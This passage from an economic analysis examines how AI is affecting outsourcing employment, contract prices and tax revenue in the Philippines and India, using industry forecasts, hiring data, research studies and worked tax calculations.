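- work with companies on a ten-year plan showing which jobs AI will affect, where and how many
- require an assessment of the effect on workers before major uses of AI go ahead
- sort uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether skills, data and laws are ready
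- coordinate the introduction of AI with changes in education and training
- set ethical limits, for example on the monitoring of workers.

The council could slow an Indian bank's adoption of AI, but it could not stop an American bank from replacing its Indian contractor. Limiting the contractor's own use of AI might make the contractor more likely to lose the contract. The government could still use the council's plan to identify which cities to prepare.

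In the Survey's preface, the chief economic adviser V. Anantha Nageswaran assigns probabilities to three scenarios for the world economy in 2026. He gives a 40–45% chance to a more fragile continuation of 2025 and the same to a disorderly breakdown in relations between the major powers. The remaining 10–20% is for a chain of crises that could be worse than 2008, in which investors lose confidence in debt-funded data centres while wars or trade disputes add to the damage.

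The Survey's worst case covers a collapse in AI investment, a shortage of credit and a sudden fall in capital flows to countries such as India, with pressure on the rupee. It does not cover AI replacing Indian IT workers, although Storyboard18's report on the Survey merged the two. Such a collapse might even delay that replacement if it left AI suppliers less able to offer low prices, though clients in a recession would probably cut outsourcing budgets too. India's Department of Economic Affairs later wrote that the 2026 war around the Strait of Hormuz had brought the worst case closer. Because its reason was geopolitical, the warning gives no reason to expect more job losses from AI.

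### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

IBPAP's range for 2028 is the clearest published forecast supporting this case. IBPAP cut its earlier target of 2.5 million workers, but the cut is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it might seem, because the old target was so high. Punongbayan calculates that reaching it would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, faster than the 8.2% Nearshore Americas reported for 2023. The new best case of 2.14 million needs only about 4% a year.

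The low and high ends of the range imply almost the same revenue per worker in 2028, about US$23,500, or 10–11% more than in 2025. They differ mainly in how much clients buy. Both are consistent with a large jump in output per worker only if prices fall almost as much.

| Measure | Slow decline | Growth in skilled work |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine jobs, end of 2028 | About 1.84 million | Close to 2.14 million |
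| Philippine revenue, 2028 | About US$43 billion | Close to US$50.5 billion |
| GCCs and health care | Grow too slowly to offset losses in contact centres | Add more jobs than contact centres lose |
| Indian services exports | Still rise in dollars, with fewer workers | Rise in dollars, with more workers |

The 1.84 million figure assumes that the sector reaches 1.96 million jobs by the end of 2026 and then shrinks by 3% a year. Zapanta reports the 1.96 million as IBPAP's forecast, though IBPAP's *Industry Overview* gives 1.94 million. The 3% rate is implied by NITI Aayog's worst case for Indian technology services. The 1.84 million figure is slightly below IBPAP's low estimate. The revenue figures are the two ends of IBPAP's range.

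Either way, tax from the sector's workers should not suddenly collapse. If the sector declined slowly, this revenue would stagnate, and the first people to suffer would be school-leavers and graduates unable to find a first job. They would not appear in the layoff figures, and most could not claim unemployment benefit because they had never paid contributions. A finance ministry would see the decline earlier in the number of new recruits outsourcing firms register for social security than in the number of layoffs.

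## What jobs, contracts and experiments show about the speed of change

By late 2026 AI had done more to lower the price of outsourced service work than to reduce the number of people doing it. Some clients were asking for discounts of a quarter or more, but Philippine contact centres were still adding staff and India's largest IT firms had begun adding staff again. Headcounts are the best evidence of what has happened so far, but contract terms are a better guide to the next year or two because firms agree on them before they adjust their staffing.

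### Philippine employment is still growing

The Philippine contact-centre and business-process segment employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 60,000 more than in 2024 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). Its trade body expects 1.73 million in 2026. AI systems that can talk to customers should threaten these jobs first, so the growth is strong evidence that employment had not collapsed by the end of 2025.

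The trade body expects the segment's revenue to rise from US$33.9 billion to US$35.7 billion in 2026 (Manila Bulletin, 2026). That would raise revenue per worker by only about 2%, before adjusting for inflation. If AI were quickly taking over calls, revenue per worker would be rising much faster or total revenue would be falling.

The sector's overall growth looks similar until 2027. The first three rows below come from *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026), and the last is derived from IBPAP forecasts that BusinessWorld reported in July 2026.

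| Year | Growth in revenue | Growth in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| 2025 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 7.1% | 1.5% |

The gap between revenue growth and employment growth was smaller in 2025 than in 2023. IBPAP expects the big change in 2027, when revenue per worker would rise by more than 5%, with the sector earning US$45.3 billion and employing 1.99 million workers. The pessimists also expect a big change in 2027, but they think revenue will fall.

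IBPAP has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million at best. Its worst case is 1.85 million, which is close to the 2025 total but would mean losing 140,000 jobs, or 7%, in a single year if the sector reaches 1.99 million in 2027. Madrid blamed AI, foreign competition and clients who take longer to commit, and said the worst case allows for poor infrastructure, a shortage of skills and policies that put off investors.

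The Philippine central bank is less optimistic about revenue than the industry. It has cut its forecast for the sector's revenue growth from 4% to 2.5% for 2026 and from 4% to 3% for 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *滙豐報告：AI 未致菲律賓 BPO 就業崩潰 營收目標反遭下修* (方, 2026). If revenue per worker keeps rising by 2% a year, revenue growth of 2.5% would support only about 10,000 new jobs in 2026. In September, the industry association IBPAP still hoped for more than US$50 billion of revenue by 2028, according to *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028* (Desiderio, 2026).

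The Taiwanese report also covers an analysis in which the bank HSBC found no AI-driven collapse in Philippine outsourcing jobs and suggested that AI may have strengthened the industry by making workers more productive. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues in Fortune that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up first in India and the Philippines. Yet Philippine unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and India's fell from around 7% to 6%.

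Unemployment rates are too broad a measure to reveal job losses in outsourcing. Outsourcing provides 3.7% of Philippine jobs, so losing a tenth of them would raise unemployment by less than 0.4 percentage points even if nobody found other work. The recovery from the pandemic would have hidden a loss of that size. Slok's other point, that call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, is much stronger.

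Some losses may also be missing from the job counts. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC, an American outsourcing firm, did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers after the telecoms company Verizon ended a contract, and that Wipro did the same to about 400 in Cebu. If employers still count them as staff, the losses will appear in the totals up to six months late. The known cases are small, though, compared with the 4,000 jobs that Concentrix, another American firm, has promised at a new site in Quezon City.

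### Why the Indian figures seem to conflict

India's five largest IT services firms added a net 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They had added 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The five firms, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, employ more than a million people, so the 2026 gain was at most 1.6%.

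The comparison makes 2026 look better than it is, because TCS made large cuts in 2025. Its workforce shrank by 19,755, or 3.2%, from July to September of that year, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025). IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* reports that the five firms' combined headcount fell by 7,389 in the financial year to March 2026. They have since added about twice that number.

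Two staffing companies have nevertheless reported falls of 3%. TeamLease Digital's figure, which Business Standard quotes, is for hiring, and a company's workforce can grow even when it hires fewer people. If a firm recruits 200 people one year and 194 the next, its hiring has fallen by 3%, but if 170 people leave in the second year, it still gains 24.

Xpheno's figure is harder to reconcile with the firms' own. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports it as a 3% fall in headcount in 2026. Xpheno counts IT and engineering roles at leading technology companies, whereas the firms count all their staff, including trainees and people who process payrolls or invoices. Both figures can be right if engineers are leaving while other staff and trainees arrive. But Xpheno's data include TCS, whose total workforce had grown for three quarters in a row, so some of the conflict may come from how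 Xpheno collects its data. The companies' totals deserve more weight because the firms publish them with their quarterly results.

Neither source covers the whole industry. Multibagg AI, an investors' news feed and not a strong source, cites Nasscom figures showing that India's technology workforce grew by 135,000 in 2026 to 5.9 million. Most of the growth came from global capability centres, which are offices that foreign companies run themselves. If an American bank moves work from Infosys to its own centre in Hyderabad, Infosys loses staff but India may lose no jobs. Multibagg AI also reports that hiring by these centres is volatile and dropped sharply in April.

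### Contract prices are falling faster than jobs

The pessimists' best evidence comes from contracts. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian IT firm, said clients were demanding the same work for 25% to 30% less, according to *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*, a Reuters report from August (Sai Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026). Some clients were also using AI to take work back in-house, and new contracts were getting shorter.

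The way clients pay is changing too. About 80% of TCS's contracts in finance, human resources and other business services now tie fees to results, roughly double the share in late 2023. In one recent deal, HCLTech agreed to work for the German energy company E.ON without payment for the first year, with later fees depending on efficiency gains. In another, Cognizant and Daimler Truck agreed to share any savings from AI.

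This matters for jobs because hourly billing discourages a supplier from saving labour. Suppose a task takes five hours at US$20 an hour, and AI cuts it to three. A supplier that bills by the hour loses US$40 of its US$100 in revenue. A supplier with a fixed fee keeps the US$100 and saves two hours of wages, at least until the client renegotiates. Outcome-based fees therefore give suppliers a reason to cut staff sooner. They also make revenue a poorer guide to employment, since the supplier's income can hold steady while its workforce shrinks. (Tax on profits may then hold up better than tax on wages.)

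Mohit Joshi, the head of Tech Mahindra, said that rivals were already building productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years into their prices. If that means output per worker, it is 8–12.5% a year, faster than the 6% annual growth in demand that HFS Research assumes. Joshi called such bids irrational, and Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. A supplier that wins a contract at such prices will have to cut staff or take a loss if the extra demand does not arrive.

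So far the effect on total revenue is much smaller. The bank Nomura expects lower prices due to AI to reduce Indian IT firms' revenue by 3–4% in the financial year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). It thinks the pressure could begin to ease within two or three quarters. If discounts were 25–30%, a loss of that size would mean clients repriced between a tenth and a sixth of the firms' business in the year. Either most contracts have not yet come up for renewal, or most clients are getting smaller discounts than Persistent's clients want.

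If most contracts are still waiting for renewal, more price cuts will follow. The case for slow change relied on contracts that run for years, but *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that clients increasingly revisit them early. Suppose a supplier has three-year contracts, a third of which come up for renewal each year. If clients halve their orders only on renewal, the supplier loses a sixth of its work in the first year. The loss rises to a third if clients with another third of the contracts reopen them early and also halve their orders.

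The rating agency Crisil expects muted growth in India's IT services sector in both this financial year and the next, and blames weak spending in America and Europe as well as AI, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). The article describes a four-year slowdown, which therefore began before AI agents could do much of the work. Growth at the four big Indian firms is also slow partly because they are losing market share to mid-sized Indian rivals. In April–June 2026 revenue grew by 1–3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, but by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge.

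Nasscom, the industry's trade body, accepts part of the pessimists' case in a report published in November 2026. It describes a "12-18 month reset period" in which AI erodes the advantage of cheap labour and some clients take work back, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). It also says that revenue growth is becoming less tied to headcount growth. Nasscom would presumably prefer to tell clients and investors otherwise, so these admissions are more credible than its forecast of a recovery afterwards.

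### New graduates and mid-career staff

Indian IT firms used to hire many graduates each year for basic coding and testing under a smaller group of managers. V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, told Reuters that this "pyramid model is gone", because coding agents now do the basic work. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Crisil expected few net additions to the workforce that year or the next.

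The firms' recruitment plans do not yet support Balakrishnan's view. Infosys hired 8,000 new graduates between April and September and aimed to hire 20,000 over the year, while TCS planned to hire 25,000. The research firm UnearthInsight estimates that graduates made up 60–65% of the net increase in staff at the top five firms. But its founder, Gaurav Vasu, expects those firms to add fewer than 30,000–40,000 people over the full year, which Vasu says is the lowest figure in the past decade.

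IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reports that overall demand for technology workers in India rose by 10% in a year, while demand for entry-level IT staff eased.

Companies are laying off more workers with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support than they are replacing, according to Neeti Sharma, who runs TeamLease Digital. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, but many of the dismissed workers lack the skills for those jobs. If this pattern spreads, the first people to need help will include experienced workers with families and mortgages as well as graduates who cannot find a first job.

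### What AI resolves without a human

Outsourcing jobs would disappear fastest if AI could deal with customers by itself. The best-known figures on this come from companies with an interest in the result. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the company was recruiting people again because cutting costs had hurt quality. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, said in September 2025 that it had reduced its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

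These figures predate the coding agents of late 2025 and every model released in 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do. Nasscom's November 2026 report says self-service AI is reducing the need for people to handle routine contacts. This fits the direction of the company figures, but the report does not measure how fast that need is now falling.

Resolution rates can also overstate how much work AI replaces. A company may count a chat as resolved because the customer gave up, and the same customer may telephone the next day. AI also tends to take the easy cases. Suppose it resolves half of all contacts, but those would have taken an agent four minutes each while the rest take eight. The contact centre would still need two-thirds of its agents, and they would spend the whole day on difficult calls.

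### The customer-support experiment

The best study of AI in this kind of work is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore, and pointed them to useful documents.

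The company introduced the assistant in stages, starting mainly in late 2020, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet, before and after the change. Access to the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

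The gain for beginners matters in the Philippines because a large part of the contact-centre workforce there is always new. Malaya reported in 2024 that around 40% of these workers leave each year. An AI assistant that shortens training could make Philippine centres cheaper and more reliable, which would help them keep clients. It could also do this for competitors in countries where agents have less experience.

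With a 15% productivity gain, the same number of chats needs about 13% fewer agents, but the study does not show that the company employed fewer. The agents all worked for one company, which chose when each group got the assistant, so the design is weaker than a randomised trial. The assistant ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, years older than the systems clients can buy in 2026, and people still sent every reply. The study is good evidence that early AI helped agents, but it provides little evidence about whether later AI can replace them.

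### Exposure studies, interviews and job advertisements

Exposure studies cover the whole workforce but provide even less evidence about timing. In a 2025 IMF working paper on the Philippine labour market, Cucio and Hennig combined employment data with two scores for each occupation. The AI exposure score measures how much the abilities the job requires overlap with what AI can do. The complementarity score measures how far features of the job, such as face-to-face contact or responsibility for serious mistakes, make AI more likely to assist workers than to replace them.

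Cucio and Hennig found that about a third of Philippine jobs are highly exposed to AI, and that more than half of those also score high on complementarity, meaning AI is more likely to assist the workers than replace them. About 14% of all workers are in jobs that AI could do and that have little of this protection. At current employment, that is about 7 million people, nearly four times the entire outsourcing workforce, so most of them must work in other industries. The study therefore addresses a broader question than the rapid loss of outsourced work.

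The 14% figure depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between AI helping workers and replacing them. BMI grouped jobs in a similar way but put about a quarter of Philippine workers in the vulnerable category. The exposure scores also come from American job descriptions and from judgements about AI made before ChatGPT. Philippine agents may do a different mix of tasks, and AI can now do more of them. Neither score accounts for what AI costs, whether a client trusts it or when a contract ends, so the 14% cannot be used to forecast job losses in any particular year.

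Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 exporting firms for the World Bank's *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*. Interviews can show how managers divide work between staff and software, which job counts don't record. But 40 firms are too few to measure losses across an industry, and firms that had already closed could not be interviewed. The interviews also date from 2025 or earlier, before managers had much experience of AI agents. Asian Journal's *AI could lift productivity but pressure routine BPO work, World Bank says* (2026) summarises more recent studies, in which the World Bank and the Philippine government expect AI to raise productivity but lower the value of some routine work.

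Job advertisements come closer to measuring what employers do. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* of October 2025 found that, after the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for the jobs that AI could most easily replace fell by about 20% relative to those for other jobs. This is the World Bank's best evidence that employers have already changed their behaviour. But it covers South Asia and not the Philippines, and technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic boom in the same period, which may explain part of the fall. Companies that stop advertising may also keep their existing staff, so the number of jobs would fall only as people leave.

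### American measures against offshoring

The United States is considering three measures that could reduce outsourcing without any help from AI:

- **The Keep Call Centers in America bill.** Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025. Employers would have to warn the government 120 days before moving call-centre work abroad, and those that moved it could lose access to federal grants and loans. Customers could ask for an agent in the United States.
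- **The proposals from the Federal Communications Commission.** These could affect phone, cable and internet companies, which the commission regulates, but would have much less reach over banks or hospitals.
- **The outsourcing tax.** Senator Bernie Moreno's HIRE Act, introduced in September 2025, would charge American companies 25% on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers.

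At the start of December 2026, all three were still proposals. The two bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The commission's proposals do not depend on that date.

The tax would matter most because it would cover software and back-office work as well as calls. Suppose a client pays US$100 for a service and AI cuts the price to US$70–75. A 25% tax would raise the client's cost to about US$88–94, cancelling more than half of the saving. The client could avoid the tax by buying an AI system from an American company, so a law meant to bring jobs back to the United States could speed up automation instead.

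Even a proposal can affect decisions, as Punongbayan warned, so it is hard to say what caused a particular loss. Ammachchi doesn't say why Verizon ended its contract with TTEC. Verizon might have been using more AI, moving work to another supplier or preparing for new rules. Indian hiring is also hard to interpret. Openings for technology workers fell by 14% in June 2026 to a 28-month low. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to changes in the American market and adds that visa problems may bring more workers home.

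Contracts outside the United States help to separate the causes. E.ON and Daimler Truck are German companies, so American politics does not readily explain why they want a share of the savings from AI. If companies were bringing work home, American call-centre employment should also be rising. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* (Lewis), in which a seller of voice AI cites CMP Research figures, reports that it fell by more than 218,000, or about 8%, between 2024 and 2025. The 60,000 jobs that Philippine contact centres added in 2025 could account for at most 28% of that fall. AI, other offshore countries and weak demand may each explain part of the rest. The seller has an interest in showing that AI replaces people, so the figure needs confirmation.

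If Philippine or Indian firms start losing work, the cause will be easier to identify. Losses confined to American clients would point to American policy, but AI would be the likelier cause if British and Australian clients cut their orders at the same time as American ones.

### Early signs of a sudden break

Annual job totals would show a sudden break too late to be of much use. The figures below should change sooner. The last column gives rough thresholds, set well outside what has happened so far.

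| Indicator | Latest reading | Source | Sign of a sudden break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts in Philippine contact centres | About 100,000 | Context.ph | Employers withdraw most of them within two quarters |
| Philippine workers on floating status | At least 1,500 alleged at one firm | Ammachchi | Several large firms suspend thousands in the same quarter |
| Loss of Indian IT revenue to AI-related price cuts | 3–4% in 2026–27 | webindia123 | The loss doubles in 2027–28 |
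| Staff at India's five largest IT firms | Up 16,055 in six months | Business Standard | Most of the five shrink by 3% or more in one quarter |
| Graduate recruitment | 20,000 planned at Infosys, 25,000 at TCS | Business Standard | Firms postpone start dates or withdraw offers |

Contract prices should change first. The most telling months will be those after clients set their annual budgets, especially if many clients renegotiate contracts that still have years to run. Lower prices can bring in more work, so a fall in prices alone wouldn't show whether AI is replacing outsourced work. It would be alarming if the volume of work fell too.

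Vacancies should fall next, because employers can withdraw unfilled posts without dismissing anyone. Context.ph's *AI boosts BPO productivity, talent shortage bites* reports that the unfilled posts in the Philippines reflect a shortage of people with the right skills. Employers can also cut staff quickly by not replacing people who leave. A contact centre that loses 40% of its workers each year would shrink by roughly a tenth in a quarter if it stopped hiring. The sector as a whole would shrink more slowly, because many people who leave move to another contact centre, and fewer would resign if nobody else was hiring.

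One month's drop in job openings is not enough to show a trend. Openings in India fell in June, but by August IANS was reporting that demand had risen over the year. TCS's job cuts in 2025 are a better benchmark for the speed of change. If every large employer shrank at that pace for a year, the workforce would fall by about 12%.

The Philippine labour department is best placed to give early warning, because employers must notify it at least a month before they make workers redundant. Monthly counts of workers on "floating status", or temporary suspension, could give the finance ministry up to six months to prepare, because a worker suspended in January may not formally lose the job until July.

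## How much tax is at stake in the Philippines and India

In the Philippines, an outsourcing worker on average pay generates about ₱38,500 a year in income tax and VAT for the treasury, and more than twice that for social insurance funds. In India, a software engineer who earns ₹15 lakh (₹1.5 million) a year pays about ₹164,000 in income tax and goods and services tax (GST). Taxes on the companies themselves matter less, especially in the Philippines, where tax breaks remove much of the tax on profits.

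### Where the two governments get their tax

The Philippine national government collected taxes worth 14.4% of GDP in 2024, according to the Department of Finance's *National Government Cash Budget of GDP* (2025). In 2025 it collected ₱4.08 trillion in taxes, BusinessWorld reports, about three-quarters of it through the Bureau of Internal Revenue and most of the rest through customs. That was about 14.5% of GDP, based on Manila Bulletin's (2026) report that the year's deficit of ₱1.58 trillion was 5.6% of GDP. Schwellnus gives a figure of about 18%, which also counts local taxes and social contributions.

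The table compares that broader Philippine figure with the taxes that India's central government expected to collect when it presented its budget for 2025-26.

| Share of GDP | Philippines, all levels of government | India, central government |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | About 3% | 4.0% |
| Company profits and other income | About 3% | 3.0% |
| Goods and services | About 8% | 4.9%, including customs duties |
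| Social contributions, property and other | About 4% | Very little |
| Total | About 18% | 12.0% |

Indian states collect a further 6–7% of GDP in their own taxes, so the two countries raise similar shares of GDP overall. India's Ministry of Finance puts the central government's revenue at 9.1% of GDP for 2022–25. This is lower than 12% because it excludes the taxes the centre passes on to the states, although it includes some non-tax income.

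Few people in either country pay income tax. In the Philippines, people pay it only if their taxable income exceeds ₱250,000 a year, and Schwellnus puts the average salary in 2023 at ₱242,718. The tax bureau received about 1.4 million annual returns that year, equal to 3% of the number of employed people. More people than that pay income tax, because employees with a single employer usually don't have to file, but an outsourcing worker on the industry's average pay is still among the minority who pay it.

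### What Philippine outsourcing firms pay

An ordinary Philippine company pays 25% of its profit in tax, or 20% if it is small. Most big outsourcing firms pay less under two laws, CREATE (2021) and CREATE MORE (2024), which set out the tax breaks for approved investors, many of them in economic zones. New projects generally pay no tax on profits for four to seven years. For the next 10 to 20 years they choose one of two regimes:

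- **The 5% special rate:** The firm pays 5% of its gross income, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. This replaces all other national and local business taxes.
- **Enhanced deductions:** The firm pays tax on profit in the usual way but subtracts some costs more than once, including labour, electricity and research. CREATE MORE also cut the rate from 25% to 20% for these firms, a change that a presentation for the Addis Tax Initiative describes as part of the government's response to the global minimum tax on multinationals.

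A contact-centre company with revenue of ₱100 million and the cost structure reported in the 2021 official survey would spend ₱44 million on pay and ₱42 million on other expenses, leaving a profit of ₱14 million. For the special rate, we assume that pay and half of the other expenses count as direct costs. Under enhanced deductions, the law lets the company deduct an extra half of the pay of staff who deliver the service, which we assume is three-quarters of all pay.

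| Tax regime | What the firm pays tax on | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Profit of ₱14 million at 25% | ₱3.5 million |
| Tax holiday | Nothing | 0 |
| 5% special rate | Gross income of ₱35 million | ₱1.75 million |
| Enhanced deductions | Nothing, because the extra ₱16.5 million deduction exceeds the profit | 0, before any minimum tax |

The special rate is 5% of gross income, which comes to 12.5% of this firm's profit. Enhanced deductions can remove the tax, but only while the firm employs many people. If it replaced its agents with software, it would lose most of the extra deduction and start to owe tax.

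The government collects almost no VAT from the firm itself, because the firm's exports are zero-rated and it can reclaim the VAT on its purchases. The government therefore loses no VAT when the foreign sales disappear, though it may have to pay overdue refunds.

### What one Philippine agent pays

The Davao agent from earlier earned the sector's 2021 average of ₱440,411. That average includes supervisors and managers as well as agents, but pay has also risen since 2021. At the tax rates in force in 2026 and the contribution rates of 2025, the income tax works out as follows:

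1. The pay includes a compulsory thirteenth month of about ₱33,900, which the government does not tax.
2. The agent's own social contributions, about ₱32,900, are also free of tax.
3. That leaves taxable income of about ₱373,600.
4. The first ₱250,000 is exempt, and the rate on the remaining ₱123,600 is 15%, so the tax is about ₱18,500.

The employer and agent together pay 15% of monthly salary to the Social Security System, which provides pensions and unemployment benefits, and 5% to PhilHealth, the public health insurer. They also pay ₱400 a month to Pag-IBIG, a housing savings fund. The total is about ₱86,100 a year, of which the employer pays ₱53,200.

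The VAT estimate is rougher. The standard rate is 12%, but Schwellnus reports that the Philippines collects only about 45% of what it would receive if everyone paid that rate on all consumption. Applying the same shortfall to the agent's take-home pay of about ₱389,000 gives roughly ₱20,000 in VAT, if the agent saves nothing. The maximum is about ₱41,700, if every purchase carried the full tax. Outsourcing workers probably pay more VAT than the average shopper because they buy more in malls and chain restaurants, but they also pay rent and help relatives who shop at street markets.

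The next table compares these payments with what the same person would pay in a factory job at the average manufacturing wage of US$270 a month, converted at 55 pesos to the dollar.

| Yearly payment | Outsourcing job | Factory job | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | ₱18,500 | 0 | ₱18,500 |
| VAT | ₱19,900 | ₱9,100 | ₱10,800 |
| Social contributions | ₱86,100 | ₱40,400 | ₱45,700 |
| Total | ₱124,500 | ₱49,500 | ₱75,000 |

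Social contributions make up more than two-thirds of the public revenue from the agent's job. If the agent turns to unregistered work, the social insurance funds lose all ₱86,100 of those contributions.

A new recruit on ₱25,000 a month pays about ₱3,800 a year in income tax, while a manager with taxable income of ₱1.2 million pays ₱202,500, as much as eleven average agents. The income tax lost therefore depends heavily on which workers leave. If firms stop recruiting but keep their experienced staff, income tax revenue will barely fall at first.

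A worker who leaves outsourcing can also keep paying tax by becoming self-employed. Self-employed people with sales of up to ₱3 million can choose to pay 8% of what they earn above ₱250,000 instead of income tax and the tax on small businesses' sales. If the agent found freelance work online at the same income and registered it, the tax would be about ₱15,200, not much less than before. But it would be harder to collect, because no employer would withhold it for the tax bureau.

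### What Indian outsourcing firms pay

India has mostly ended its tax holidays for software exporters. A unit in a special economic zone used to pay no tax on export profits for five years and tax on half of them for the next five. It could then get five more years of relief on profits it reinvested. The government closed the scheme to new units in 2020, so the last holidays will run out in the mid-2030s. Most companies now choose a rate of about 25.2%, including surcharges, and give up most tax breaks in return.

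For global capability centres, the rule that sets their taxable profit matters more than the tax rate. The 15.5% safe harbour sets taxable profit at 15.5% of a centre's spending, so a centre taxed at 25.2% pays about 3.9 rupees in tax per 100 rupees it spends. India's 2026 budget opened this option to many more companies by raising the eligibility limit from ₹3 billion to ₹20 billion, according to *Budget 2026*, a tax alert from the accounting firm EY (Bhat and Parthasarathy, 2026). Approval lasts up to five years, so a centre that joined in 2026 could count on the same margin until about 2031.

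India also zero-rates exports under GST. The 2026 budget proposed extending this treatment to firms that arrange services between other parties, if the client is abroad. Until then, India had taxed these "intermediary services" based on the supplier's location. Bhat and Parthasarathy expect this to let capability centres offer a wider range of work from India. The change would also make India rely slightly more on taxing wages and spending for its revenue from the sector.

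The same budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they provide from Indian data centres. A foreign AI supplier could therefore run its service from a data centre in Mumbai, replace Indian engineers, and owe India no tax on its own profit. If a related company ran the data centre, India would still tax that company on a profit equal to 15% of its costs.

### What one Indian engineer pays

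Suppose an engineer in Bengaluru earns ₹15 lakh a year, a plausible salary for someone with several years' experience but well above what the big IT firms pay new graduates. The level of pay matters a great deal because in 2025 the government raised the income that people can earn without paying income tax from ₹7 lakh to ₹12 lakh. Employees also get a standard deduction of ₹75,000, so they start to pay above ₹12.75 lakh.

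| Salary | Income tax before the 2025 change | Income tax since |
|---|---|---|
| ₹8 lakh | ₹23,400 | 0 |
| ₹12.75 lakh | ₹83,200 | 0 |
| ₹15 lakh | ₹130,000 | ₹97,500 |
| ₹25 lakh | ₹434,200 | ₹319,800 |

Employers withhold this tax from salaries each month, as in the Philippines. The engineer's household also pays about ₹67,000 in GST if it spends ₹10 lakh, split equally among items with no GST, such as rent, items taxed at 5%, and items taxed at 18%. Karnataka also charges a professional tax of ₹2,500.

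Social contributions are a smaller part of the total in India than in the Philippines. Under the 2025 rules, an employer can limit provident fund contributions to those due on the first ₹15,000 of monthly pay, in which case the engineer and employer together pay ₹43,200 a year. Most of that goes into the engineer's savings account, so losing it would reduce retirement savings more than government revenue.

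If the engineer's pay fell by a fifth, to ₹12 lakh, the engineer would owe no income tax. India could therefore lose a good deal of revenue without mass layoffs, simply because clients who demand discounts force IT firms to hold down pay. The Philippines may soon be in a similar position. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. wants to raise the tax-free limit to ₱350,000, and under the tax bands in the House bill, the average agent's income tax would drop from ₱18,500 to about ₱3,500. A pay cut of about 6% would then eliminate it.

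### A narrow base, concentrated in a few cities

About 30 million people, or 2% of India's population, paid income tax in 2023-24. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said about 10 million more people would pay none after the 2025 change. Those who still pay include many of the experienced engineers that IT firms have been dismissing faster than replacing. New graduates, whose jobs the public has worried about most, mostly earned too little to pay income tax even before the change.

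India's income tax also comes disproportionately from a few places. Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, has about 5% of India's people but supplied about 12% of its income and corporate tax in 2023-24. Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, supplied more than a third. Karnataka's figure somewhat exaggerates its importance, since a company may pay tax in Bengaluru on business it does elsewhere.

Karnataka's own budget receives little of this money. The central government gives the states 41% of the revenue from most of its taxes, under a formula that favours poorer states, and Karnataka gets about 4% of the states' share. Of the engineer's ₹97,500, about ₹1,500 returns to Karnataka, less than the state collects from the engineer in professional tax.

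Karnataka loses far more when engineers stop spending and buying homes. The state keeps roughly half of the GST on what they buy locally, and it taxes alcohol, fuel and vehicles. It also collects stamp duty of about ₹4 lakh on an ₹80 lakh flat, which is more than four years of the engineer's income tax. A young engineer who fears redundancy may put off buying a flat long before losing a job, so Karnataka could run short of money before the central government's receipts from salaries fall. Many states would struggle to cover such a shortfall, since only 11 had enough revenue to cover their day-to-day spending in 2024-25, according to India's Ministry of Finance.

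### Is a lightly taxed sector cheap to lose?

If outsourcing firms shrank, the treasury would lose little from the firms' own taxes, because they pay so little, but it would lose more from the taxes their workers pay. It would also lose workers' taxes if a firm survived by replacing workers with AI.

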